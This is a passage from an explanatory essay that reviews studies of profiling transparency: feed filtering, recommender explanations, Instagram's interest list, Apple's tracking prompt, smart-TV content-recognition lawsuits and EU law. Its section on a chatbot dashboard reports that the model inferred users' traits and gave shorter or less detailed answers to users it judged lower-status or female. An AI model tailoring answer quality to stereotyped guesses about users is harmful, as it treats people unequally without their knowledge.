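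Salvi and colleagues' results and Tang and colleagues' can both be true, because a person can trust a chatbot less and still take the book it recommends. Neither study shows much about acceptance of profiling, because Salvi and colleagues promoted books at random, and almost nobody in Tang and colleagues' study opened the window that contained the profile.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations, put the same advert at four different points in or around the answer, and asked people to compare the versions. Across 18,576 judgements, people tended to prefer versions in which the advert was less visible, and labelling it shifted their preference towards the end of the answer. Each comparison was between two labelled adverts or two unlabelled ones, so the results don't show whether people want labels.

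*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which two found adverts in chatbots acceptable and 31 found them unacceptable. The sample was tiny, and the question didn't mention paying for the service instead. When researchers raised that alternative for *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), people who used chatbots for free preferred adverts, while subscribers preferred to keep paying. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that most platforms rely on advertising partly because users are more sensitive to prices than to the number of adverts.

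Free users who choose adverts over a subscription may only be tolerating the adverts. They also haven't necessarily agreed to be profiled, since a chatbot could match an advert to the question just asked without keeping a record of the user.

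## Experiments that show people how a feed or chatbot sees them

The advertising experiments mostly told people, in one sentence, which data an advert was based on. Other researchers have shown people much more, including the posts a feed left out, the interests a company assigned to them and a chatbot's guesses about their age and education. In several of these studies, people reacted to their own profile rather than to an invented shop, though many of the samples were small.

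### The posts Facebook left out

For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each person whether a public post from a hypothetical friend called Sarah would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook filtered the feed. When they missed a friend's post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or not visited often enough.

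People who knew about the filter had not been Facebook members for noticeably longer than those who didn't. They did use the site more often, about 27 times a day compared with 7, and all of them had tried the feed's settings. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about it, and they said the audience figures Facebook gave them for each post had made them suspect a filter.

The researchers then showed each participant two columns, one with everything their friends had posted over a week or less and one with the posts Facebook had put in their feed. "I never knew that Facebook really hid something!" one said. Eleven people discovered that friends who seemed to have gone quiet had still been posting, and some had assumed that a friend didn't want them to see the posts. Nineteen of the 40 were dissatisfied or angry, particularly when posts from close friends and relatives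 were missing.

The anger often faded within the same session. Many of the hidden posts turned out to be things like birthday greetings between other people, and 21 participants came to appreciate the filter. When participants could move a sample of posts between "shown" and "hidden", they moved only 17% on average. They were less happy with Facebook's choice of people, and wanted to see more or less of 43% of the friends on their lists.

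Two to six months later, 30 of them answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one had started to manipulate what they saw, for example by switching to a chronological feed or by being choosier about what they "liked". One had stopped using Facebook because, she wrote, "I felt like I was being lied to".

Eslami and colleagues conclude that knowing about the filter increased satisfaction over time. Their figures show only that satisfaction rarely fell, because they counted people who felt the same together with people who felt better. Even if all ten people who didn't reply had become less satisfied, 24 of the original 40 would have been at least as satisfied as before. But the study had no control group, and satisfaction with a feed isn't acceptance of profiling. The two columns showed people what the filter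 had removed, but not the data Facebook had used to decide what to remove.

### Disappointment and explanation

An experiment on grading, not media, suggests why people's reactions to the same explanation can differ. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people in an online course who marked one another's essays. Software then adjusted the marks to allow for harsh, lenient or unreliable markers. The learners had also marked their own essays, and Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if they had given themselves more than two points above the mark they received.

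He randomly varied what they read beside the grade. One group saw a sentence saying that the grade came from their peers. A second read a short paragraph on how the software corrected for bias, and a third read the same paragraph and saw the original marks and the adjustments. Everyone then answered four questions about whether they understood the process, thought it fair and accurate, and trusted their markers. The table gives the average of these answers on a scale from 0 to 6.

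| Explanation | Disappointed learners | Other learners |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Paragraph on the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Paragraph, original marks and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When the explanation was a single sentence, disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others did. A paragraph of explanation closed that gap, but it returned when the explanation also included extra detail such as the original marks. Kizilcec suggests that people who get the result they expected hardly examine an explanation, while disappointed people search it for a reason. They can accept a bad result if the procedure seems fair, but seeing the original marks may confuse them or turn their attention back to the result.

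The gap in trust closed partly because trust was 0.70 higher among disappointed learners who read the paragraph, and partly because it was 0.48 lower among the others who read it, though the second difference could be due to chance. Only 34 people read that version. The paragraph also presented the adjustment as a way to make grades fairer, so it reassured people as well as informed them. A notice saying that a feed adjusts its ranking to sell more advertising would be just as informative but might well lower trust.

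In the Facebook study, more detail calmed people down because the hidden posts were mostly dull, and seeing them showed people they had missed little. A learner who saw the original marks, by contrast, was looking at a disappointing result again. The content of the detail may therefore matter more than the amount. Dev might be reassured to read that his service compares him with similar viewers, but annoyed again to see that it has classified him as the parent of a small child.

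### The interests Facebook had on file

In September 2018, Pew directed a nationally representative sample of 963 American Facebook users to the page where the company listed the interests and traits it had assigned to them for advertising. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019) reports that 88% found categories there. Most had not known that the list existed. Of all the users, 59% said the list described them accurately and 27% said it didn't. Fifty-one percent were uncomfortable that Facebook had made the list, and 36% were comfortable.

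People may have known in general that such inferences were possible. In a separate Pew survey a few months earlier, 84% of American social media users thought it would be easy for the sites to work out their race or ethnicity, and 71% thought so for their politics. Evidently, many people believe a company could profile them but don't know that it already keeps a profile of them.

Discomfort was more common among people who thought the list was wrong (78%) than among those who thought it was right (48%). But the second group was larger, so most of the uncomfortable users thought their list was accurate. Out of every 100 users, about 28 were uncomfortable with a list they thought was accurate, and about 21 with one they thought was inaccurate. Companies therefore could not solve the problem just by making better guesses. If everyone who judged their list had found it accurate, and discomfort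 had stayed at 48%, the number of uncomfortable users per 100 would have fallen only from 49 to about 41.

### Reasons for recommending a film

Recent studies use language models to explain recommendations. In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) built a film recommender that describes each person as a mixture of five types of viewer, such as "The Thought Provoker" and "The Nostalgic Visionary". Suppose Dev is 60% the first type, who would rate a film 4.5 out of 5, and 40% the second, who would rate it 3.5. The system predicts he would rate it 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 4.1, high enough to recommend it.

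Students and staff at a Belgian university rated ten films each, and 326 of them later judged three recommendations. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group got no explanation of the recommendations. For the other three, a language model wrote a one- or two-sentence explanation based on the mixture of types, on films the person had liked, or on both.

The explanations made no detectable difference to how much people liked the recommended films. People said that explanations based on films they had liked helped them understand the system slightly better than those based on the mixture. But the recommender works from the mixture and doesn't directly look for films similar to ones a person has liked, so participants gave higher marks for transparency to the less accurate explanations.

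However, the comparison was not quite fair to the accurate account. The researchers had told the language model not to mention the types' weights, so it wrote sentences like "*Forrest Gump* blends an epic and emotional story". Nobody read, for example, that the system considered them 60% Thought Provoker. The study therefore tested different ways to promote a film more than it tested how people react to seeing their profile.

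### Profiles in ordinary language

A recommender usually stores a person's tastes as numbers that nobody can read. Some researchers replace these with a written profile, such as "enjoys slow crime dramas and avoids horror", which the person can read and correct. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that most studies find these systems about as accurate as conventional ones, although their main intended benefit is to let users see and check the profile.

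Researchers often haven't measured that benefit. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles from the pictures, sound or video of things a person had chosen, then tested whether editing a profile changed the recommendations. A language model made all the edits, adding or removing one concept at a time. This can show that the system responds to an edit as intended, but not that people would want to make one, understand what it did or feel better about being profiled.

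A profile can also seem accurate to the person it describes without being very useful. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak link between how well people felt a written profile represented them and how well it worked for recommendations.

*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a clickable imitation of TikTok with sliders for five kinds of data, including search history and friends' activity. A coloured icon on each video showed which kind had contributed most to the recommendation, and a diary linked the user's actions to later changes in the feed. The 19 people who tried it said it helped them understand how their actions shaped recommendations and made them trust the system more. But the sliders did not control a real feed, so participants were trusting a description of the controls that they could not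 test.

### A chatbot's guesses about its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) let people change a working chatbot and see the result immediately. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. For each piece of text in a conversation, the model produces a list of 5,120 numbers at every layer of its network. The researchers wanted to know whether those numbers contained information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

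The researchers needed conversations with people whose traits they knew, so they had language models write 13,900 with invented users. They added an unfinished sentence to each one, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's internal numbers at the end of that sentence. They then trained a *linear probe* for each category, such as "older adult". A probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from the examples, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

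In a simplified probe that uses only three numbers, if the model's numbers are 2, −1 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 1, the total is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.6. The standard conversion, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2.6), gives 0.93, so the dashboard would show that the chatbot was 93% confident that the user was an older adult. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on invented conversations that the researchers had kept out of the training.

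To change the chatbot's guess about a user, the software adds a pattern of numbers associated with the chosen trait to the model's internal numbers while it writes an answer. This can change the content of the answer as well as its tone. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

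Nineteen people asked a chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used the plain chatbot for one task, a version that displayed its guesses about the user for another, and a version that also let them change those guesses for the third. After six messages, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on invented conversations. Over whole conversations, the guesses were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

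Several participants had not known that a chatbot formed any picture of them. Five felt uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. Yet participants strongly wanted to see the guesses, averaging 6.1 out of 7, and wanted the controls almost as much. One said of the chatbot's picture of her, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

Many participants used the controls to find out how the chatbot treated other kinds of people. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, and when he lowered the socioeconomic status setting, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also found the answers better with that setting and said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile.

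Ten participants linked their trust to whether the chatbot's guesses about them were right. Using the controls to correct a mistake increased trust, but discovering stereotypes often reduced it. Participants who lost trust this way had good reason to, because they had learned something true about how the chatbot treated them.

The sample was small and unusual, since 16 of the 19 participants were students or researchers, nine had doctorates, and only two were over 35. Even if the sample had been random, finding five uncomfortable people among 19 would be consistent with roughly 10% to 50% of the population feeling uncomfortable. Participants filled in questionnaires after the plain chatbot and after the version with controls, but not after the version that only displayed the guesses, so the ratings don't separate the effect of seeing a profile from the effect of being able to change it.

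The dashboard also revealed profiling that a list of stored data would miss. Nobody had designed this model to record its users' education, and its estimates started from "unknown" in each conversation. A user could delete every saved file about herself and still get a shorter answer because of how she phrased her question.

### Spotify Wrapped and Instagram's list of interests

Commercial services also show people parts of their profiles. The best-known example is Spotify Wrapped, the music service's yearly summary of listeners' most-played artists and songs, shown on colourful cards designed for sharing. Many listeners enjoy Wrapped, and it makes data collection visible to people who might otherwise not think about it.

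But a count of plays records what someone did, and people can learn little from it about what a company might infer. Suppose a service concluded from a listener's late-night playlists that she was depressed. It would have little reason to put that on a card, since few people would share it. Someone who posts her top five artists has shown that she is comfortable with friends seeing those five names. She hasn't accepted any inference or use that the cards leave out, and a summary of last year's listening gives her no chance to refuse one.

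Instagram's Your Algorithm goes further by listing inferred interests and letting people add or remove them. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta, Instagram's owner, built the system behind it. A language model reads a sample of the person's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words. Other software looks for events in the person's history that support each interest, drops interests with too little support, applies policy filters and merges duplicates. Instagram then shows only a ranked selection of the remaining interests.

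In Meta's own review, 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an interest was that the user had watched the content without being interested in it (41%). Another 29% of the rejected interests had been temporary.

The list is accurate partly because it leaves things out. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues compared profiles with a fuller reference list that a language model had written. Requiring at least three supporting events raised the share of correct interests from 70% to 77% but lowered the profiles' coverage of the reference list from 46% to 29%. The requirement is a sensible way to avoid showing people wrong guesses, but a user can approve of every item and still have seen only a small part of what the company could say about her.

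Guo and colleagues don't claim that their list shows everything the recommender has learned. It also covers only recommendations, so even a complete version wouldn't show people how Meta uses their data for advertising. The list that Pew's respondents saw in 2018 was less comfortable to read, because it included a political label for half of them and an "affinity" with an ethnic group for a fifth.

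Unlike Wrapped, Instagram's list measurably affects what people see. On the day people added interests, they received a matching video for an average of 80% of them. For a random group of users, Meta switched off the software that acts on the list, and the share fell by about 34 percentage points. This implies that very roughly 46% of new interests would have got a matching video without the software. A user who adds "painting" and then sees a painting video can't tell whether she would have seen it anyway.

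The control works, but its effect is limited. For 83% of eligible users who had added interests, videos matching those interests made up at least 5% of recommendations, which is a low bar. Users liked 11.6% of these videos, compared with 9.9% of their other recommendations, but they skipped them slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. What people say they want evidently differs a little from what keeps them watching, and a company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to favor the latter.

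### Controls that people forget

A list of interests helps only people who remember to use it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied this for ten days with 15 viewers of YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. All had a browser extension in which they could write what they wanted to see more of or avoid. For one group, the extension also adjusted the feed automatically and showed small prompts during viewing, for example asking whether a video fitted a preference or suggesting a new preference after a dislike. The other group got no prompts and had to start the adjustment themselves.

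| Average result | With prompts and automatic adjustment | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions to preferences per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Ease of use, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

An average of 0.14 amounts to one revision for every seven people. Those who made no revisions had not decided that their feeds were fine, since only a fifth of what they saw was what they wanted. They were more likely to forget that the extension existed or lose track of what they had asked for. People may therefore leave controls unused because they forget about them, as well as out of contentment or resignation.

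The prompts did not make the extension feel harder to use, which is evidence against the fear that any visible control must spoil casual viewing. Ten days is short, however, and the feeds may have improved more because of the automatic adjustment than because of anything people learned from the prompts. The extension also had to analyse each video and monitor the person's reaction to determine when to show a prompt, so people gained more say over one company's profiling by accepting monitoring by another piece of software.

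## What people do when tracking is disclosed and can be refused

In most of the experiments so far, people could rate an advert or adjust a profile, but few could refuse real profiling in a way that lasted. iPhone owners can refuse at least one kind. Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy has required apps to ask permission before they track someone across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt has two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and apps may not withhold features from people who refuse. This comes close to a proper test of acceptance, because people learn that a company wants to track them and can easily say no.

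### Apple's prompt

Published estimates of the share of iPhone users who allow tracking differ about tenfold. In May 2021, the analytics company Flurry reported that 4% of American users allowed it, based on a daily sample of about 2.5 million active users of the new iPhone software. Its worldwide figure was 12%, from a sample of 5.3 million. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising for app makers, published rates of roughly 40% to 46% in 2021 and 2022, counting only people who had seen a prompt asking for permission.

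The choice of denominator alone can make reported opt-in rates differ widely. Suppose an app has 1,000 users. Of these, 300 have used Apple's setting to block all tracking requests, and another 300 haven't yet reached the point where the app asks. The other 400 see the prompt, and 160 of them allow tracking. The app's owner could truthfully report a rate of 40% (of the 400 who saw the prompt), 23% (of the 700 who have made some choice) or 16% (of all users).

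A high opt-in rate may also reflect which apps show the prompt, since a company that expects refusals can skip it and do without the tracking. App makers also choose when to show the prompt, and many first show their own screen explaining why people should agree. The same person may let a weather app track them but refuse a social network, so a rate across apps measures the share of prompts accepted, which can differ from the share of people who accept tracking.

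Even on AppsFlyer's figures, most people who saw the prompt did not allow tracking. That matches what people tell pollsters much better than the results of the pizza experiment did. But tapping "Ask App Not to Track" on Instagram only stops Instagram from following someone into other companies' apps. Instagram can still profile her from what she watches on Instagram. Kim and colleagues found that people minded tracking on other companies' websites more than tracking on the site they were using, so many who refuse Apple's prompt might have allowed tracking within the app itself.

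### How a default makes a rate

For years before Apple's prompt, American web users could opt out of behavioural advertising by clicking a small icon on an advert, under an industry programme called AdChoices. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions came from users who had done so. An impression is one showing of one advert, so the figure isn't quite a share of people, but it is very small either way. The gap between the two measurements probably reflects how the choice was presented rather than a change in Americans' views on advertising, since AdChoices allowed tracking by default and Apple's prompt required an answer.

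Suppose that, of 1,000 television owners, 200 want automatic content recognition (ACR) enough to turn it on themselves, 150 dislike it enough to turn it off, and 650 won't open a menu to do either. Suppose also that 40% of those 650 (260 people) would press "yes" if the television made them choose.

| How the television handles ACR | Owners with ACR on | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Off until the owner turns it on | 200 | 20% |
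| Owner must press "yes" or "no" during set-up | 200 + 260 | 46% |
| On until the owner turns it off | 1,000 − 150 | 85% |
| On, with a switch so obscure that only 50 of the 150 objectors find it | 1,000 − 50 | 95% |

Viewers have the same attitudes in every row, yet a manufacturer could quote 95% as proof that they are happy and a campaigner could quote 20% as proof that they aren't. Provided the viewers who made a choice all understood what they were doing, at least 20% want ACR, and at least 15%, the share who switch it off, object to it. The rates don't show what the other 650 think.

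The wording of the choice also affects how many people accept. In *To Opt-In or Opt-Out?* (2001), Bellman, Johnson and Lohse asked people taking an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. When an empty box was labelled "Notify me", about 48% ended up on the notification list. When it was labelled "Do NOT notify me", about 96% did. Ticking the box took the same effort in both versions, so much of the difference came from whether leaving it empty counted as a yes or a no.

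Apple's prompt has no default of this kind, but its wording isn't neutral. "Track" sounds unfriendly, and many people would probably answer differently if the button offered "more relevant adverts". Others may tap whichever button dismisses the message fastest. The result is still much better evidence than a rate based on inaction, but it only shows how people respond to this particular question.

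### Feeds without profiling

The European Union also lets people refuse profiling within a platform. Article 38 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. For example, TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. The rule doesn't cover Netflix, because Netflix chooses its own catalogue rather than showing material its users upload.

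Article 38 doesn't require platforms to publish how many people choose these feeds, and there is far less public evidence on their use than on Apple's prompt. A usage figure would also be hard to interpret, because the profiled feed is normally the default and people have to find the alternative.

Platforms can make profiling harder to refuse. In interim proceedings in October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the alternative feed on Facebook and Instagram easier to reach and to keep users' choice of it in place. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that users who chose that feed were returned to the profiled one when they reopened the app. If 5% of users wanted the alternative but took the trouble to select it on only one visit in five, it would account for 1% of visits, and Meta could conclude that hardly anyone was interested.

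People may also reject a feed without profiling for reasons unrelated to data. A feed of generally popular videos can be dull. Someone who tries it and returns to the profiled feed has chosen the more entertaining option, but might still prefer recommendations based on a few topics she picked herself.

### Vizio and the missing question

A more basic problem with televisions is that owners may not have been asked at all. The Federal Trade Commission and New Jersey sued Vizio in 2017 over automatic content recognition (ACR) on 11 million sets. According to the complaint, as summarised in *4 Times Smart TVs Were Accused Of Collecting User Data Without Consent* (Hood, 2026), sets sold from August 2014 had ACR on by default and gave buyers no on-screen notice. Vizio also installed ACR remotely on older sets, and their owners received a pop-up that did not mention the collection of viewing data.

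Vizio settled these allegations for $2.2 million, and no court ruled on them after a trial. The agreed federal court order required the company to disclose the collection prominently, get people's "affirmative express consent" and delete the data it had collected before March 2016. If the allegations were accurate, the millions of sets running ACR before then are not evidence that viewers accepted it.

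### The Texas cases

In December 2025, Texas sued Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL under its consumer protection law. Its case against Samsung was mainly about how the company asked for consent. According to State AG Report's *Texas AG strikes Samsung deal over smart TV data collection*, the state alleged that Samsung used unclear disclosures during set-up to steer people into enabling automatic content recognition (ACR), then made opting out difficult with fragmented settings and multi-step menus.

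A judge in the case granted a temporary order against Samsung on 5 January 2026, but quickly withdrew it after discovering that a hearing was already scheduled. He refused the order at that hearing four days later, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Samsung Defeats Texas' Bid to Halt TV Tech Following Court Error* (2026). The ruling decided only whether Samsung had to stop the disputed conduct while the case continued, so it didn't clear the company of the allegations.

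Samsung settled on 26 February, agreeing not to collect or process Texans' ACR data without their express consent and to introduce clear and conspicuous consent screens. It maintained that its software had never broken state law, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'* (2026).

LG followed on 11 May with an agreed judgment, a settlement that the two sides put before the court. LG must get consent when it makes the disclosure or immediately afterwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Changes Data Collection Consent to End Texas TV Spy Suit* (2026). The attorney general's press release, reprinted in Texas Border Business' *Texas Families Gain Control Over TV Privacy Following Paxton's Agreement with LG*, describes a pop-up explaining how LG may collect and use viewing data. The National Law Review adds that LG must also post the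 disclosure on its website and may not transfer viewing data to the Chinese Communist Party.

Lawyers have described the main change in two ways. The National Law Review calls it a "meaningful, upfront opt-out", while Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Attorney General reached settlement with LG Electronics* describes "affirmative express consent", which is an opt-in. For the invented owners above, the figure would be 85% with an opt-out and 20% with an opt-in. If the TV collected nothing until the owner answered a pop-up, the figure would fall in between and would depend a good deal on the size and colour of the buttons. If LG and Samsung published the exact screens and how many Texans pressed each button, those counts would be better evidence about smart-TV owners than any survey.

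The cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still pending on 11 May. It is also unclear from Texas's press releases whether owners in other states get the new screens. Nebraska filed its own suit against TCL in November 2026. Its attorney general alleges that TCL records everything people watch and sells the information to data brokers and advertisers without giving viewers a meaningful chance to opt out, according to KVSH's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Suit Against TCL For Illegally Spying On Nebraskans* (2026).

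### The dispute over LG

On 7 September 2026, after LG's settlement with Texas, the hardware-testing outlet Gamers Nexus published a two-hour investigation of LG TVs, which Rijo (2026) describes in *One LG TV mapped 38 devices on the network*. Its researchers recorded network traffic, took apart LG's software and installed a security certificate on a TV to intercept its encrypted messages.

Researchers compared an LG G3 television's network traffic before and after they accepted LG's agreements, using the set as a laptop monitor. Before they accepted any, the set contacted eight internet addresses in an hour, including ones belonging to LG's advertising and customer-data platforms, and transferred about 8.9 megabytes, none of it automatic content recognition (ACR) data. After they accepted the agreements, the set contacted 29 addresses 107 times, and 44 of those connections went to Alphonso,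 the company that runs LG's ACR.

So on this set, ACR ran only with the owner's permission. If she refused everything, the television would still have regularly contacted LG's advertising servers, which she may not have expected. The investigators' estimate that such a set sends 6.4 gigabytes a month is less useful, because it assumes the television is on day and night, sending 8.9 megabytes an hour. At five hours a day, the total would be about 1.3 gigabytes.

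Gamers Nexus also alleged that some sets keep recording after people think they have stopped. LG denies this. *LG's denial confirms the part that applies to every smart TV* (Popa, 2026) reports that LG confirmed its sets scan the home network for other devices and called this standard in the industry. In a longer statement, LG said that no sensitive feature is on by default, though *LG responde a acusações sobre gravação de conversas nas Smart TVs* (Tek Notícias, 2026) notes that LG didn't answer every accusation there.

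The Portuguese consumer group Citizens Voice has asked the country's courts to check LG's statement against the published tests, according to TechRadar's *LG faces legal action over alleged smart TV spying*. The group wants some sets taken off sale and others updated, but the recording claims remain allegations.

"On by default" has become an ambiguous phrase. Samsung, LG and Amazon told The Verge in November 2026 that ACR is off by default on their sets, and Roku said the same of its equivalent in the United States. Yet Anselmi and colleagues call opting in the "default option when setting up the TV". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a set may collect nothing until someone answers, while its set-up screens lead most people towards "agree". *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* adds that platforms presented the same choice differently.

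### Whether the off switch works

A refusal is also poor evidence if it has no effect, and an owner can't see whether it had one. For *Watching the Watchers*, the Northeastern team tested this in an automated living room they built, with 12 televisions from ten manufacturers. The sets ran eight operating systems, which together cover about 95% of American smart TVs. The team put each set through ten situations, including antenna broadcasts, streaming apps, an HDMI device and a mirrored phone screen, first with ACR on and then after opting out through the set's own menus. They ran 5,943 experiments in total, or about 25 for each combination of television, situation and setting.

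The researchers identified the ACR servers by playing content they controlled and looking for servers whose traffic changed with what was on screen. They then compared that traffic before and after opting out, and found that it stopped on most sets. The table lists the exceptions reported in *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions*, which takes them from The Verge's account of the study.

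| Television | After opting out | What the company tells people |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Related traffic fell but continued with antenna, HDMI and Samsung's own streaming | Collection stops at once, and Samsung deletes earlier ACR data |
| Roku | ACR still applied to The Roku Channel, Roku's own service | The television's menus don't mention this |
| TCL running Roku's software | The same | The menus disclose the limit |
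| Vizio | Related traffic did not change | The traffic is routine operational data, such as diagnostics |

This doesn't establish that the Samsung and Vizio sets ignored the refusal. Almost all the traffic was encrypted, so the researchers could see each message's destination, time and size, but not its contents. The same server might receive fingerprints, error reports and brief signals that keep a connection open. The researchers also couldn't see whether the companies processed or kept what arrived.

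The amount of traffic doesn't show whether a set is reporting what people watch, either. A simple 64-digit fingerprint like the one described earlier takes eight bytes, so sending two a second would use about 58 kilobytes an hour. The LG set in the 2024 study exchanged 264 kilobytes an hour while idle. Real fingerprints may be much larger, but a set could in principle report a whole evening's viewing with very little data, and heavy traffic could consist entirely of diagnostics.

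A researcher could test the diagnostic explanation by opting out, then alternating between a programme in the ACR library and a blank screen. If the remaining traffic rose during the programme and fell during the blank screen, that explanation would look much weaker. Intercepting the messages, as Gamers Nexus tried to do with its certificate, would be an even better test where the set allows it. More simply, a regulator can demand the company's records.

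Over three hours, the flaw in Vidaa's system let the Northeastern researchers receive ACR results from more than a million other people's televisions. Vidaa has since added a login requirement, but the messages were still unencrypted when The Verge published its report on 4 November. Encryption normally hides such messages, which protects owners from this kind of exposure but also stops them from checking what their own sets send.

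In earlier tests, Anselmi and colleagues (2024) ran Samsung and LG sets through six situations for an hour each, with the owner logged in or out and opted in or out. Opting out stopped the traffic to automatic content recognition (ACR) servers on both brands, and being logged in made no difference. The Samsung result seems to contradict the newer Northeastern study, but the two studies used different models at different times and identified the servers differently. Anselmi's team mostly looked for addresses containing "acr", and would have missed a server with a less obvious name, while the Northeastern team looked for servers whose traffic changed with the picture. The sets may have changed, or the newer method may have found more servers.

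RTINGS tested TVs from the major brands, streaming boxes and a smart monitor, and similarly concluded in *Testing Smart TV Tracking* that the opt-outs "were not fake". Turning the setting off generally stopped the ACR traffic where the testers could identify it, but on many sets they couldn't separate it from other background communication.

Together, the three sets of tests suggest that most opt-outs do something, but owners of several popular brands can't be sure how much. Dev is resigned to tracking and leaves ACR on because he doubts that refusing would help. He is probably too pessimistic if his TV is one of those whose traffic stopped. If he owns a Vizio, his doubt is reasonable, and the company's denial alone is unlikely to remove it.

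Companies also differ in what they do with data collected before someone opts out. Samsung says it deletes viewing data from its servers. Under Roku's policy, the company keeps the data, may still share it with third parties, and continues to show personalised adverts. Similar opt-out buttons therefore have different effects, and a survey would not show this difference if it counted both groups of owners as "opted out".

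### What European law requires

Viewers in the EU have stronger rights on paper, although the rules are split between several laws. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must tell people why it uses their data. It must explain the logic of its profiling only where software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. A film recommendation wouldn't normally count. People can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop.

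Where a company relies on consent, the GDPR rules out some of the designs in the table of invented owners. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The ePrivacy Directive also generally requires consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. ACR for advertising is hard to fit into that exception. A set that turned ACR on with one button during set-up and hid the off switch four menus down would be difficult to defend under these rules, though a particular set may not comply with them.

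The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to label adverts and disclose the main criteria they use to choose who sees each advert and what to recommend. Platforms may not target adverts using profiles based on sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions, or use profiling to target adverts at users they are reasonably certain are children. These rules have applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024.

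The EU's AI Act covers the kind of television that the caravan imitated. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses a system for emotion recognition or biometric categorisation has had to inform the people exposed to it, with exceptions for some police uses. Emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Biometric categorisation uses such data to sort people into groups, for example by age. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that use biometric data to infer certain traits, including race, political opinions and sexual orientation.

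The definitions leave a large gap. A television that inferred from Dev's face that he was sad would have to inform him, but one that inferred it from the films he watched late at night would not, because a viewing log isn't biometric data. The duty is also only to inform, so a sign like the one outside the caravan might satisfy it. The "kill switch" that visitors asked for would have to come from another law or from the manufacturer.
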